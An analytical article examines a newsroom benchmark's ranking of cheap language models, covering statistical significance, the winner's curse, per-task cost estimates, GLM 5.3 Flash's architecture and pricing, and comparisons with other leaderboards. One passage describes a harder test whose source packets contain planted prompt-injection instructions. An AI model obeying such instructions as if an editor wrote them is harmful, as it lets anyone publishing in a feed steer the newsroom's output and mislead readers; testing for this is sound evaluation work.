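For GLM to have the higher total, it must have won its one task by more than Kimi won its seven combined. If the grades were again in tenths, Kimi gained at least 0.7 from its wins, so GLM must have won its task by at least 0.8. A gap that large between two strong models is hard to attribute to taste in prose. It is more likely that Kimi broke a basic requirement of the task or returned nothing usable.

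evaluma's *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance*, a tutorial for a benchmarking tool, describes the general problem. A few exceptional results can pull a model's average above that of rivals which beat it nearly everywhere else. The tutorial's answer is an Elo rating, the system chess players use, which counts how often each model beats each opponent and ignores by how much.

The choice between the average and the count of wins depends on how the model will be used. A newsroom that publishes stories without review might well prefer GLM, because one disastrous story can do more harm than seven slightly better ones do good. If an editor checks every draft and can reject the disastrous one, Kimi looks like the better choice. Neither result is conclusive. If the models were equally good and each of the eight decided tasks were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as seven to one would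 happen about 7% of the time. The single difference of 0.8 raises the standard deviation to about 0.25, beyond the worst row of the table, and the margin of error to about 0.16, well above the lead of 0.025.

RuntimeWire has not reported how the tasks split between GLM 5.3 Flash and Step. Step could have won more of them than GLM did.

### Why the winner's score is probably too high

Every score depends partly on ability and partly on luck. When several models have similar ability, the one that comes first probably had good luck. Its score therefore tends to overstate its ability, even though no individual grade is biased. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

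The effect can be as large as the lead. If the top five models were equally good, and the differences between any two of them had the standard deviation of 0.1 assumed earlier, the highest of the five scores would be, on average, about 0.024 above their common true level. The leader would finish at least 0.025 ahead of the runner-up about one time in six, so a table like RuntimeWire's would not be rare.

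If RuntimeWire repeated the test, GLM's score would be more likely to fall than to rise, and the opposite is true for DeepSeek's. Running GLM and Step on new tasks would avoid this problem, because neither model would have been selected for its luck on those tasks.

### Which gaps are more likely to be real

Under the same assumption, two models' scores must differ by more than 0.064 for the usual test to separate them. GLM's leads over Claude (0.067) and Gemini (0.075) both pass, but the lead over Claude would fail if the standard deviation were 0.11 instead of 0.1. No other pair among the top five is far enough apart. The claim that three cheap Chinese models outwrote Claude therefore has modest support for GLM and less for Step and Qwen.

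Six models also make fifteen pairs, so comparing them all gives fifteen chances of a false alarm. A common correction divides the permitted 5% risk among the pairs, which raises the gap needed for significance to about 0.108. Only the five gaps between DeepSeek and the other models exceed that.

Some leaderboards show this uncertainty in their rankings. A University of Basel leaderboard for document-processing tasks puts ≈ beside any model whose difference from the first in its group is within sampling error. It estimates this error by repeatedly resampling each run's inputs and recalculating the scores. Bowyer and colleagues found that such resampling also gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests, so it would not fully solve the problem with twelve tasks. With the simple margin of 0.064, ≈ would appear beside Step and Qwen, and GLM would share first place with them.

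A couple of failed generations could explain why DeepSeek finished last, even though its gap to Gemini was 0.150, or 1.8 points over the twelve tasks, much larger than the 0.025 lead at the top. A model can return an empty answer, hit a time limit or run out of tokens before it finishes, which leaves the judge little or nothing to grade. DeepSeek's total was 8.6 out of 12. If two of its answers scored zero, it averaged 0.86 on the other ten, about level with Gemini's overall score. If three did, its average on the other nine was 0.956, higher than GLM's score on the full set.

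A gap of 0.150 spread evenly over many tasks is strong evidence that DeepSeek writes worse. But if two failures account for the whole gap, the margin of error grows to about 0.22, and the gap is no longer significant even by the simple test. Repeated failures would still matter to a newsroom, which can't publish an empty page, but the fault would be in the model's reliability or RuntimeWire's settings, not in DeepSeek's prose. DeepSeek's twelve individual grades would show whether the gap is spread over many tasks or comes from a few failures, and rerunning any task with a zero would take minutes.

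## Why is GLM 5.3 Flash cheap, and does a task really cost $0.0002?

RuntimeWire's cost figures are easier to check than its ranking, because the models' makers publish their prices. It put GLM 5.3 Flash at $0.0002 a task, Gemini 3.7 Flash at $0.0011, and Claude Opus 5 (Fast) at $0.0334, about 167 times as much as GLM 5.3 Flash. RuntimeWire calls these figures directional, so they are meant to show roughly how much more one model costs than another.

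### A large model that uses few of its parameters

A language model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training. An ordinary model uses all of them to produce each token, so a model twice the size needs about twice the computation. GLM 5.3 Flash is a mixture of experts, which means that its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few that look most useful for it. According to Z.ai's documentation, the model has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion of them, or about 5.6%, for each token. By the usual rule of thumb of two arithmetic operations per parameter used, each token takes about 36 billion operations, compared with 640 billion if the model used all its parameters.

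The design saves computation but not memory. The router may pick any expert for the next token, so the operator has to keep all of them loaded, which takes 320 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A machine with that much memory is economical only when many customers share it, which is why the model is cheap to rent by the token. A small newsroom that ran its own copy for a few hundred stories a day would probably pay far more per story.

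Z.ai has been reducing the share of parameters its models use per token for some time. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. The more recent GLM-5.2 has 744 billion and uses 40 billion, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. GLM 5.3 Flash is similar in total size to GLM-4.5 but has 45 layers instead of 92.

### Cheaper long inputs

The second saving is in attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier text when it produces a token. In standard attention, the model compares each new token with every token before it, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also has to store data about every earlier token in a KV cache, which grows with the document.

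GLM 5.3 Flash replaces standard attention with two kinds that need less computation. Linear attention updates a fixed-size summary of the text with each token, so the thousandth token takes no more computation than the tenth. But a fixed-size summary loses detail, such as the exact wording of a quotation 50 pages back. Sparse attention can recover that detail. A small component called an indexer searches the earlier text for the tokens most relevant to the current one, and the model attends only to those. Raschka counts 34 layers with linear attention and 11 with sparse attention.

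The indexer adds its own overhead on very long inputs, so Z.ai compresses every four entries it stores into one. Z.ai calculates that, per layer, the whole design needs a third of the attention computation and less than a quarter of the KV cache of the full-sized GLM-5.3. By the same calculation, the cache is still slightly larger than those of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

More efficient attention matters most near the model's limit of a million tokens. It would make little difference to the real cost of running an Editorial Craft task, which has a short prompt and a short answer. Customers benefit anyway, because Z.ai charges the same rate per token for short and long requests.

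### Licence, trial and price

Z.ai released the model's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run the model, modify it or sell access to it as long as they keep the copyright notice. The full-sized GLM-5.3 has a more restrictive custom licence, according to APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to models.

GLM 5.3 Flash topped OpenRouter's usage chart on the first day of its anonymous trial as Ox Alpha, the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi reported on 27 August. Some users didn't believe the model came from Z.ai because they thought the company lacked the computing power to serve so many people. Zhidongxi says it ran on 100,000 Chinese-made chips. Z.ai says it tripled the speed of its serving software on those chips and brought the cost per token to about that of mainstream Nvidia hardware, but outsiders can't easily check this.

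The list price is $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Z.ai halved both rates at launch, to $0.075 and $0.25, until midnight Singapore time on 9 September, according to *GLM-5.3-Flash pricing*, a guide from the software company eesel (Adi, 2026). The discount therefore applied on 27 August, and Zhidongxi's report on the day of the ranking also mentions it. But APIYI sold the model at the full list price from the start, so the rate RuntimeWire paid depended on where it bought access.

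A launch price can be a loss-leader, but the licence lets companies that had no part in developing the model host it, and their prices offer a check. By late November, OpenRouter's *Z.ai: GLM 5.3 Flash* listed 34 of these companies, with output prices from about $0.08 to $0.75 per million tokens. Many charged exactly $0.50, Z.ai's list price, and several charged less. Some may be losing money to win customers, but so many companies would be unlikely to sell at or below Z.ai's price if it were far below the cost of running the model.

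### How many tokens $0.0002 buys

The requested length in the Editorial Craft tasks averages about 340 words, or roughly 450 tokens. Dividing RuntimeWire's cost estimate by the output price gives the maximum number of tokens the model could have written for that amount if input tokens were free.

| Model and price | Estimate per task | Output price per million tokens | Most output tokens it buys | Left after a 450-token answer |
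|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash, list price | $0.0002 | $0.50 | 400 | None |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, launch price | $0.0002 | $0.25 | 800 | 350 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, standard | $0.0011 | $3.75 | 293 | None |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, half price | $0.0011 | $1.875 | 587 | 137 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Fast) | $0.0334 | $50 | 668 | 218 |

The last column matters because all three models can reason before they answer, and their makers charge for the reasoning tokens. Google states that its output price includes them, and Adi reports the same of Z.ai's. RuntimeWire says it set reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons, to the maximum wherever that setting existed. A model can easily use thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem at maximum effort. The estimates allow for a few hundred at most, and for none at two of the five prices.

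GLM's published $0.0002 may be rounded from anything between $0.00015 and $0.00025, which buys 300 to 500 tokens at list price. At best, that covers the answer and leaves almost nothing for the prompt. Gemini's standard price is harder to reconcile with the estimate, since a 450-token answer alone would cost $0.0017, about 50% more than RuntimeWire's figure for the entire task.

### Where the reasoning tokens went

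Perhaps RuntimeWire reached some of the models by a route that offered no effort control, so those models ran at their default settings. That would reduce the reasoning but wouldn't remove it. Z.ai's documentation says users cannot turn off GLM 5.3 Flash's reasoning and recommends the maximum effort setting. Gemini 3.7 Flash has three effort levels and defaults to the middle one, according to APIYI. Claude Opus 5 has five and defaults to "high", the third, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a launch report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This explanation works only if all three models reasoned very briefly. They might do so for a headline, but it is less likely as an average over twelve tasks.

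RuntimeWire may instead have multiplied every model's prices by the same numbers of input and output tokens, but its published figures count against this. Google and Anthropic both charge five times as much for output as for input, so any mix of tokens, if it were the same for both models, would make Claude Opus 5 (Fast) 13.3 times as expensive as Gemini at standard prices, or 26.7 times if Gemini were at half price. In RuntimeWire's figures the ratio is about 30, and at least 29 after allowing for rounding. Shared token counts could still explain the figures if RuntimeWire used a price for Gemini other than these two.

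The best explanation is that RuntimeWire counted the prompt and the visible answer but not the reasoning. Claude's figure can be used to estimate the prompt's length. A 450-token answer costs $0.0225 at the Fast price, which leaves $0.0109 for the prompt. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists input at $10 per million tokens, so that pays for about 1,090 tokens, or 800 words, of instructions and source material, which is a believable length for a news-writing task.

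With the same token counts, GLM 5.3 Flash would cost $0.0004 at list price and $0.0002 at the launch price. Gemini would cost $0.0025 at the standard price and $0.0013 at half price, while the reported cost is $0.0011. An answer of about 280 words instead of 340 would explain the difference between $0.0013 and $0.0011. All three estimates are therefore consistent if RuntimeWire used discounted prices for GLM and Gemini and counted no reasoning tokens.

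Google charges half price for Gemini requests that can wait, and in August LM Market Cap's *Gemini 3.7 Flash Pricing*, a price tracker, showed that rate as though it were the ordinary price. Software that took its prices from a similar list would also have used the half-price rate by mistake. But other combinations of prompt length, answer length and brief reasoning also fit the figures, and only RuntimeWire's token logs could show which explanation is correct.

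An API, the connection through which software sends requests to a model, normally reports how many tokens it will bill for each request. RuntimeWire could replace the estimates with actual costs by publishing those counts.

### What reasoning would add

The next table shows the cost of a 450-token answer with different amounts of reasoning, excluding the cost of the prompt. The reasoning amounts are illustrative assumptions.

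| Reasoning tokens per task | GLM 5.3 Flash, list price | Gemini 3.7 Flash, standard | Claude Opus 5 (Fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.0002 | $0.0017 | $0.02 |
| 2,000 | $0.0012 | $0.0092 | $0.12 |
| 10,000 | $0.0052 | $0.0392 | $0.52 |

GLM 5.3 Flash costs about six times RuntimeWire's estimate if it uses 2,000 reasoning tokens on a task, and about 26 times if it uses 10,000. Even the higher amount is only half a cent. At that rate, a site that writes 930 stories a day would pay about $5 a day if each story took one request, compared with nearly $490 for Claude. RuntimeWire's entire operation costs about $100 a day.

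Reasoning also takes time. Adi reports that Z.ai's own service ran at about 49 tokens a second in late August. At that speed, 10,000 tokens take nearly three and a half minutes. Another host, Databricks, ran the same weights at 273 tokens a second. A newsroom that competes on speed, as RuntimeWire did with its Black Hat story, might well pay more for a faster host.

### Nine cents a task on harder work

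Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $0.09 a task, 450 times RuntimeWire's estimate. Its figure comes from the nine tests in its Intelligence Index, which include office work, programming in a command-line terminal, customer service for a bank, questions on long documents and research-level physics. Many of these tasks take dozens of steps, and the model has to reread its earlier work as it goes, so they should cost much more. At $0.50 per million output tokens, $0.09 would buy 180,000 tokens, enough for 400 average Editorial Craft answers.

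To calculate the cost per task, Artificial Analysis adds up the cost of input, stored input, reasoning and answers, divides by the number of tasks in each test, and weights the results by each test's share of the index. Running the entire index cost $138.02. GLM 5.3 Flash produced 150 million output tokens, against a median of 64 million for comparable models. Those tokens cost $75 at list price, a little over half the total. The model may use fewer tokens on a headline than on the index's hard problems, but it's unlikely to stop reasoning altogether.

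Z.ai advertises $0.045 a task on the same index, but this is the same measurement at the launch discount, which ended on 9 September. One user, quoted by Adi, ran the model on a test of 100 software vulnerabilities for $4.21, or about four cents each.

The model scored 57 on the index in August and came first of the 173 models in its price class, as defined by Artificial Analysis. The median for the class was 18. Adi gives the full-sized GLM-5.3 a score of 60, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 61. GLM 5.3 Flash therefore came close to much more expensive models on a broad set of tasks, which is better evidence of its value than twelve pieces of news copy. By late November, OpenRouter showed its index score as 27.7, probably because Artificial Analysis had moved to harder tests, several of which appear on the same page. Scores from August and November shouldn't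 be compared.

### How much of the price gap is real

The $0.0002 figure is too low for a model that reasons at maximum effort, and it probably also depends on a discount that lasted two weeks. The evidence for a large price gap between GLM 5.3 Flash and Claude Opus 5 (Fast) is much stronger. At list prices, Claude costs 100 times as much as GLM per output token and 67 times as much per input token. GLM would have to write about a hundred times as many tokens as Claude for the two to cost the same.

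Part of that gap comes from RuntimeWire's choice of the Fast version of Claude Opus 5, which runs at about 2.5 times the normal speed for double the price. At normal speed, Claude Opus 5 costs 50 times as much per output token as GLM 5.3 Flash. Anthropic also halves the price for work that can wait, which lowers the ratio to 25. Few newsrooms can use that discount for breaking stories, because they can't wait for the results.

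GLM's wordiness narrows the cost gap further. If it writes 2.3 times as many tokens as Claude, which is the ratio of its total on the Artificial Analysis index to the median, Claude at normal speed would cost about 21 times as much per task for output. That is far below RuntimeWire's figure of 167 times.

The price gap between GLM and Gemini is less secure. Gemini's output price is 7.5 times GLM's list price, but adjusting for wordiness in the same way would reduce that to about three times. Gemini 3.7 Flash is also temporarily discounted, and the gap will widen again when Google doubles its prices on 1 January 2027.

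### The cost of editing

None of these figures includes the time an editor would need to make each model's answer publishable, which is probably the largest cost for any newsroom that reviews its copy. RuntimeWire did not record that time, and Artificial Analysis does not measure it. Assuming an editor costs $40 an hour, each second costs about 1.1 cents. By RuntimeWire's estimates, GLM 5.3 Flash costs 3.3 cents less per task than Claude Opus 5 (Fast), or about three seconds of the editor's time. Claude would therefore cost less overall if its draft saved the editor one small correction.

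If each model used 10,000 reasoning tokens, GLM would save about 52 cents. That would pay for 47 seconds of editing, which is still less time than it takes to check one doubtful quotation against a transcript.

The calculation is different for RuntimeWire, which writes about 44 stories for each one it publishes. If its software discards the other 43 without human help, the cost of each published story includes all 44. On RuntimeWire's own estimates, GLM then saves about $1.46 per published story compared with Claude, equivalent to a little over two minutes of the same editor's time. A better draft could still justify paying for Claude, but it would have to save the editor more than one small correction. Merket also publishes some stories without reviewing them individually. A cheaper model saves money on those without adding editing time, but readers see any errors that remain.

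Factual errors are likely to take the most time, because an editor has to find them first. In Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, whose results OpenRouter reproduces, GLM 5.3 Flash answered 28% of questions correctly. On the remaining questions, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining about 38% of the time. News tasks that supply source material depend less on recall, but an editor would still need to check any background the model added from memory.

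A newsroom could measure the missing cost of editing in an afternoon by giving an editor unlabelled drafts from two models, timing how long the editor takes to make each one publishable, and adding the editor's pay to the token cost.

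## Do other tests of writing and news work give the same order?

RuntimeWire had already published an Editorial Craft ranking of twelve models by 21 August. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro came first with 0.97, at an estimated $0.0091 a task. OpenAI took four of the top six places, and xAI's Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tied at 0.93.

If the tasks and rubric were the same in both runs, GLM 5.3 Flash's score of 0.942 would have put it below Sol Pro and just above Grok and Claude Opus 4.8. Sol Pro's lead over GLM, 0.028, is about the same as GLM's lead over Step and just as likely to be luck. RuntimeWire estimates that Sol Pro costs about 45 times as much as GLM but about a quarter as much as Claude Opus 5 (Fast).

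The earlier run makes Claude's fourth place look less meaningful. In that run, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.055 more than the newer Claude Opus 5 (Fast) did six days later, and that score would have placed second on 27 August. A gap of that size over twelve tasks can easily arise by chance, though Anthropic may have made its newer model worse at headlines and ledes.

Sol Pro's score of 0.97 leaves little room for improvement on Editorial Craft. It lost the equivalent of about a third of one task out of twelve, and a perfect model would score only 0.03 higher. Twelve tasks are too few to detect a gap that small, so the test can't separate the best current models from better ones.

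### Real documents, traps and stories to decline

RuntimeWire's other test of news work, Newsroom Reliability v0.2, is harder. It has 50 tasks built on packets of real source material. Some packets contain planted instructions to AI tools, a technique called prompt injection. A language model receives the editor's request and the source documents as one stream of text, so it may obey a line in a press release as if the editor had written it. RuntimeWire is exposed to this because its software monitors thousands of feeds, and anyone who publishes in one can put text in front of the model.

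For other packets, the right answer is to decline the story. That can be difficult for a model trained to do what a user asks, because the request is for an article and the packet has enough material to fill one.

RuntimeWire also had results from this test on 27 August, the day of the Editorial Craft report. The table compares the five models that finished close together in Editorial Craft.

| Model | Editorial Craft | Place among the five | Newsroom Reliability v0.2 | Place among the five |
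|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.942 | 1 | 0.695 | 2 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 0.917 | 2 | 0.588 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.900 | 3 | 0.691 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Fast) | 0.875 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.867 | 5 | 0.694 | 3 |

The two tests rank the same model higher in only four of the ten possible pairs of the five models. Two random orders would match on five pairs, on average. Three of the four matching pairs include GLM, which beat Step, Qwen and Gemini on both tests, although its margins over Qwen and Gemini on the second test were tiny.

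Claude and Step moved the most, with Claude rising from fourth to first and Step falling from second to last, 0.103 behind Qwen. GLM, Gemini and Qwen scored within 0.004 of one another, which is equivalent to a fifth of one task out of 50. Gemini's score changed by more than six times that much when RuntimeWire repeated the test, and its other result would have put it fourth.

### Why the orders differ

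Chance is enough to explain the order of GLM, Gemini and Qwen on the second test, and it may also explain Claude's 0.039 lead over GLM. With 50 tasks, that lead is significant at the usual 95% level only if the task-by-task differences have a standard deviation below about 0.14. The standard deviation is probably higher, since scores on some tasks depend on whether the model decides to write at all.

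Step's fall is harder to explain by chance. Its gap to Qwen would pass the same test unless the standard deviation was above 0.36. It could be that high if the gap came entirely from outright failures, for example if Step failed six tasks that Qwen got right and Qwen failed one that Step got right. But Step also did badly in a later comparison.

The limited room at the top of Editorial Craft is only part of the explanation. It pushes good models' scores close together, so a little luck can reorder them, but it can't by itself make a weak model look strong. The five scores on the harder test span 0.146, about twice the range on Editorial Craft, and nearly all of the extra spread comes from Step.

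The remaining explanation for Step's two results, that the tests require different skills, seems the most likely. A model can write a tidy headline from clean material and still follow a planted instruction or invent a story from a packet with too little information. Step scored 0.107 less than GLM on the harder test. About five more complete failures in 50 tasks could account for that gap and put Step last, even if it wrote every other story as well as GLM.

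A model's skill often varies widely between tasks. Fronset is a company that ranks models task by task. Its *Scores You Can — and Cannot — Trust Yet* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 9.32 out of 10 for newsletter copy and 1.02 for discovering thematic topics. Both figures come from 30 judgments and have narrow margins of error.

The harder test is the better guide for a newsroom that lets software choose and publish stories unattended. An editor who picks the stories, reads the sources and wants only a headline can give more weight to Editorial Craft. GLM did well on both. Its score on the harder test was about 95% of Claude's, at one-hundredth of the list price per output token. That result is stronger evidence of GLM's value than first place in Editorial Craft, because the harder test includes judgment calls that a short writing exercise leaves out.

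In October RuntimeWire published a composite score that combined three of its suites, or sets of tasks. Step 3.7 Flash came last of nine models with 61.2. Step may still write headlines well, since poor results in some suites can outweigh a good result in another. But it has now finished last in two broader comparisons, so its second place in Editorial Craft is a poor guide to its general usefulness in a newsroom.

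GLM 5.3 Flash was not among the nine models in the composite. The GLM entry, which scored 81.4, was GLM 5.3 Prime, a different model.

### A tie on analytical writing

Outside RuntimeWire, the most relevant results come from Fronset. One of its tasks, reference-preserving analytical writing, requires analysis that keeps its references to the source material. This is closer to writing a reported feature than a headline, although Fronset tests a component of long-form work, not a whole document. The 16 October scores are from Fronset's *A Three-Way Tie for Best Long-Form Writer. Let Price Decide* (2026), and the later figures are from its *GLM-5.3 Flash Ties Grok 4.7 for a Third of the Price*.

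| Model | Score out of 10, 16 October | Score out of 10, 31 October | Price per run, 31 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 9.19 ± 0.21 | 9.37 ± 0.23 | $0.12 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 9.22 ± 0.20 | 9.24 ± 0.20 | $0.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.10 ± 0.13 | 9.08 ± 0.13 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.64 ± 0.39 | 8.66 ± 0.37 | $0.23 |

GLM was first in mid-October and second by the end of the month, although its score barely changed. Fronset calls the top three a tie because their 95% intervals overlap.

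Fronset's rule is stricter than the usual test. Two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference between the models is statistically significant, because the two scores are unlikely to both be far off in opposite directions. If the scores are independent, the margin of error for their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For Grok and GLM that gives 0.30, well above their gap of 0.13, so they are tied. For Grok and Kimi K3 it gives 0.26, slightly below their gap of 0.29, so Grok may really be better than Kimi.

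GLM's lead of 0.58 over Claude Opus 5.5 passes both tests. This makes it more plausible that a cheap Chinese model can outscore an expensive Claude model at some kinds of non-fiction writing. It doesn't confirm the Editorial Craft order, because the task is different and Claude Opus 5.5 is a later model than the one RuntimeWire ranked fourth.

GLM 5.3 Flash also scored close to the full-sized GLM-5.3. For executive summaries of reports, Fronset gave GLM-5.3 a score of 8.6 and Flash 8.34, a tie within Fronset's margins of error. GLM-5.3 cost $0.29 a run and Flash cost $0.03.

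Fronset's method has some advantages over RuntimeWire's. By late August it had collected 239,838 scored judgments on real production work, compared with the 72 grades in RuntimeWire's six-model run. In September Fronset said it ranked a model on a task only when the margin of error was down to 0.2 points, and that 74% of its model-task pairs were still too uncertain to rank. By that rule GLM only just qualifies for a rank on analytical writing, and Grok, with a margin of 0.23, does not. Fronset also sells a service that routes requests to different models, so it profits when customers believe they should mix cheap and expensive models. It discloses this on its pages.

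### Half the attempts returned nothing

GLM's score of 9.24 is an average over only the 52% of attempts on which the model returned an answer, because Fronset leaves out failed attempts.

A tester can leave failures out of the average, which measures how good the answers are when they arrive, or score them as 0, which measures what a user gets on average from one attempt. The second score is the average quality of the answers multiplied by the answer rate. For GLM 5.3 Flash, that is 9.24 times 0.52, or about 4.8.

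| Model | Average of returned answers | Answer rate | Average with failures scored as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 9.24 | 52% | 4.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.88 | 50% | 4.4 |
| Inkling | 8.42 | 90% | 7.6 |

Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, ranks last of these three under one method and first by a wide margin under the other. Fronset doesn't give answer rates for Grok 4.7 or Kimi K3, so these figures don't show whether GLM would keep its place if they were included.

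Leaving out failures can also raise a model's average score. If GLM tends to fail on the longest and most difficult requests, its 9.24 covers easier tasks than the other models faced. The average is fair if the failures come from overloaded servers, since those have little to do with difficulty. The full-sized GLM-5.3 failed about as often, which suggests a shared cause, such as long reasoning or Z.ai's own service, but Fronset doesn't explain the failures.

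Software can retry failed requests. If each attempt had an independent 52% chance of success and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, GLM would need an average of 1.9 attempts per answer. Each answer would then cost about $0.077, still less than Grok's $0.12. Three attempts would produce at least one answer 89% of the time. Retries help much less if the same requests fail every time, and they add delays that a newsroom can't accept when covering breaking news.

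Fronset recommends trying GLM first and falling back to Grok. With one attempt at each, and assuming Grok always answers, this costs just under $0.10 on average, about a fifth less than using Grok alone. That saving is much smaller than the threefold difference in price between the two models.

The same distinction affects Editorial Craft. GLM averaged 0.942 over twelve tasks, so none of them can have scored 0, since a single 0 would have limited the average to 0.917. If GLM had answered at the same rate as on Fronset, it would have had about one chance in 2,500 of answering all twelve. Either GLM rarely fails to answer short news tasks, which is plausible, or RuntimeWire repeated or excluded the failed attempts.

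Step's score of 0.917 is what eleven perfect answers and one blank would average, and leaving out the blank would raise it to 1. A few small deductions are a far more likely explanation, but this extreme case shows how much a tester's treatment of a single failure can matter in a test this short.

### One model, two effort settings

A model's reasoning-effort setting can change its score by more than the gaps between models in RuntimeWire's table. NC Bench (2026), an independent collection of small tests, tested GLM 5.3 Flash on writing the opening scene of a murder mystery with exactly 20 words in every sentence. The score comes from a word count, not a judge model.

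At maximum effort, the model scored 85.71%, took 86 seconds and cost $0.001092. In a low-effort attempt that NC Bench recorded on the same day, it scored 40.32%, took about seven seconds and cost $0.000051. The opening sentence in the low-effort attempt was one word short. Each result comes from a single attempt, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but reasoning should help with careful counting.

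RuntimeWire estimated the cost at $0.0002 a task. At maximum effort, a short piece of fiction cost more than five times that, even with Z.ai's launch discount. At low effort, it cost about a quarter as much.

Effort may therefore explain some of the disagreement between rankings. A tester who reaches GLM through a service that sets low effort gets noticeably different writing from one who pays for the maximum. A word counter also doesn't measure imagination, so its score wouldn't reflect that both attempts opened with a dead Lord Edmund at Blackwood Manor.

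### What human voters prefer

Arena (2026) ranks models by votes from visitors, who compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Its ratings work like Elo ratings in chess, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

On 22 November GLM 5.3 Flash had a rating of 1,476 in the general text ranking, which covered 427 models and more than nine million votes. That put it outside the top 15, where the lowest rating was 1,493. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527. The 51-point gap implies that voters would prefer GLM's answer to the leader's about 43% of the time, which is respectable for a cheap model.

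The text ranking partly supports RuntimeWire's order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which may not be the exact version that came last in Editorial Craft, scored 1,436, so voters should prefer GLM about 56% of the time. That is a much smaller lead than GLM has in RuntimeWire's table.

GLM does worse in creative writing. It is again outside the top 15 in Arena's separate ranking for this, which is based on 1.5 million votes. Its rating there is probably no higher than the 1,446 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which costs less per task by Arena's measure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is on the list of models that no cheaper rival beats, but GLM is missing, as it would be if a cheaper model had matched or beaten it.

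Gemini 3.7 Flash, which came fifth in Editorial Craft, is 13th in creative writing with a rating of 1,487. If GLM's rating is 1,446 or less, voters would prefer Gemini's stories at least 56% of the time, whereas RuntimeWire ranked GLM higher. Fiction and news copy are judged by different standards, though, and a surprising image that helps a short story can ruin a correction notice.

OpenAI's results differ even more. Its models did well in the earlier Editorial Craft run, but none appears in the top 15 of either Arena ranking in November. This fits the suspicion that RuntimeWire's OpenAI judge favoured OpenAI's models, but it is weak evidence because the Arena rankings came three months later, cover different requests and include newer competitors.

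Human votes also have limits as a test of news writing. Visitors to Arena choose their own prompts and vote for the answer they like better, usually without checking it against source documents. A confident article with an invented detail could win the vote even if it would fail an editor's first check. For a newsroom, the rankings are better evidence of readability than of accuracy.

### Where newer models stand

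Three months after the Editorial Craft report, newer models hold most of the top places in both Arena rankings. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in creative writing with 1,525 points, at a median cost of $0.24 a task. Gemini 4 Argon is four points behind and costs $0.03. Claude Opus 5.5, a successor to the Claude that RuntimeWire tested, ranks fifth for general text and ties with Gemini 4 Carbon for third in creative writing.

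Other inexpensive models also score higher than GLM in Arena's general text ranking. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the successor to the Gemini model in RuntimeWire's table, is 22 points ahead and would be expected to win about 53% of the votes between them. It also ranks tenth in creative writing. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro is five points ahead of GLM in general text. Both models cost more per task than GLM, which was still on Arena's list of the best general text models for their cost in late November.
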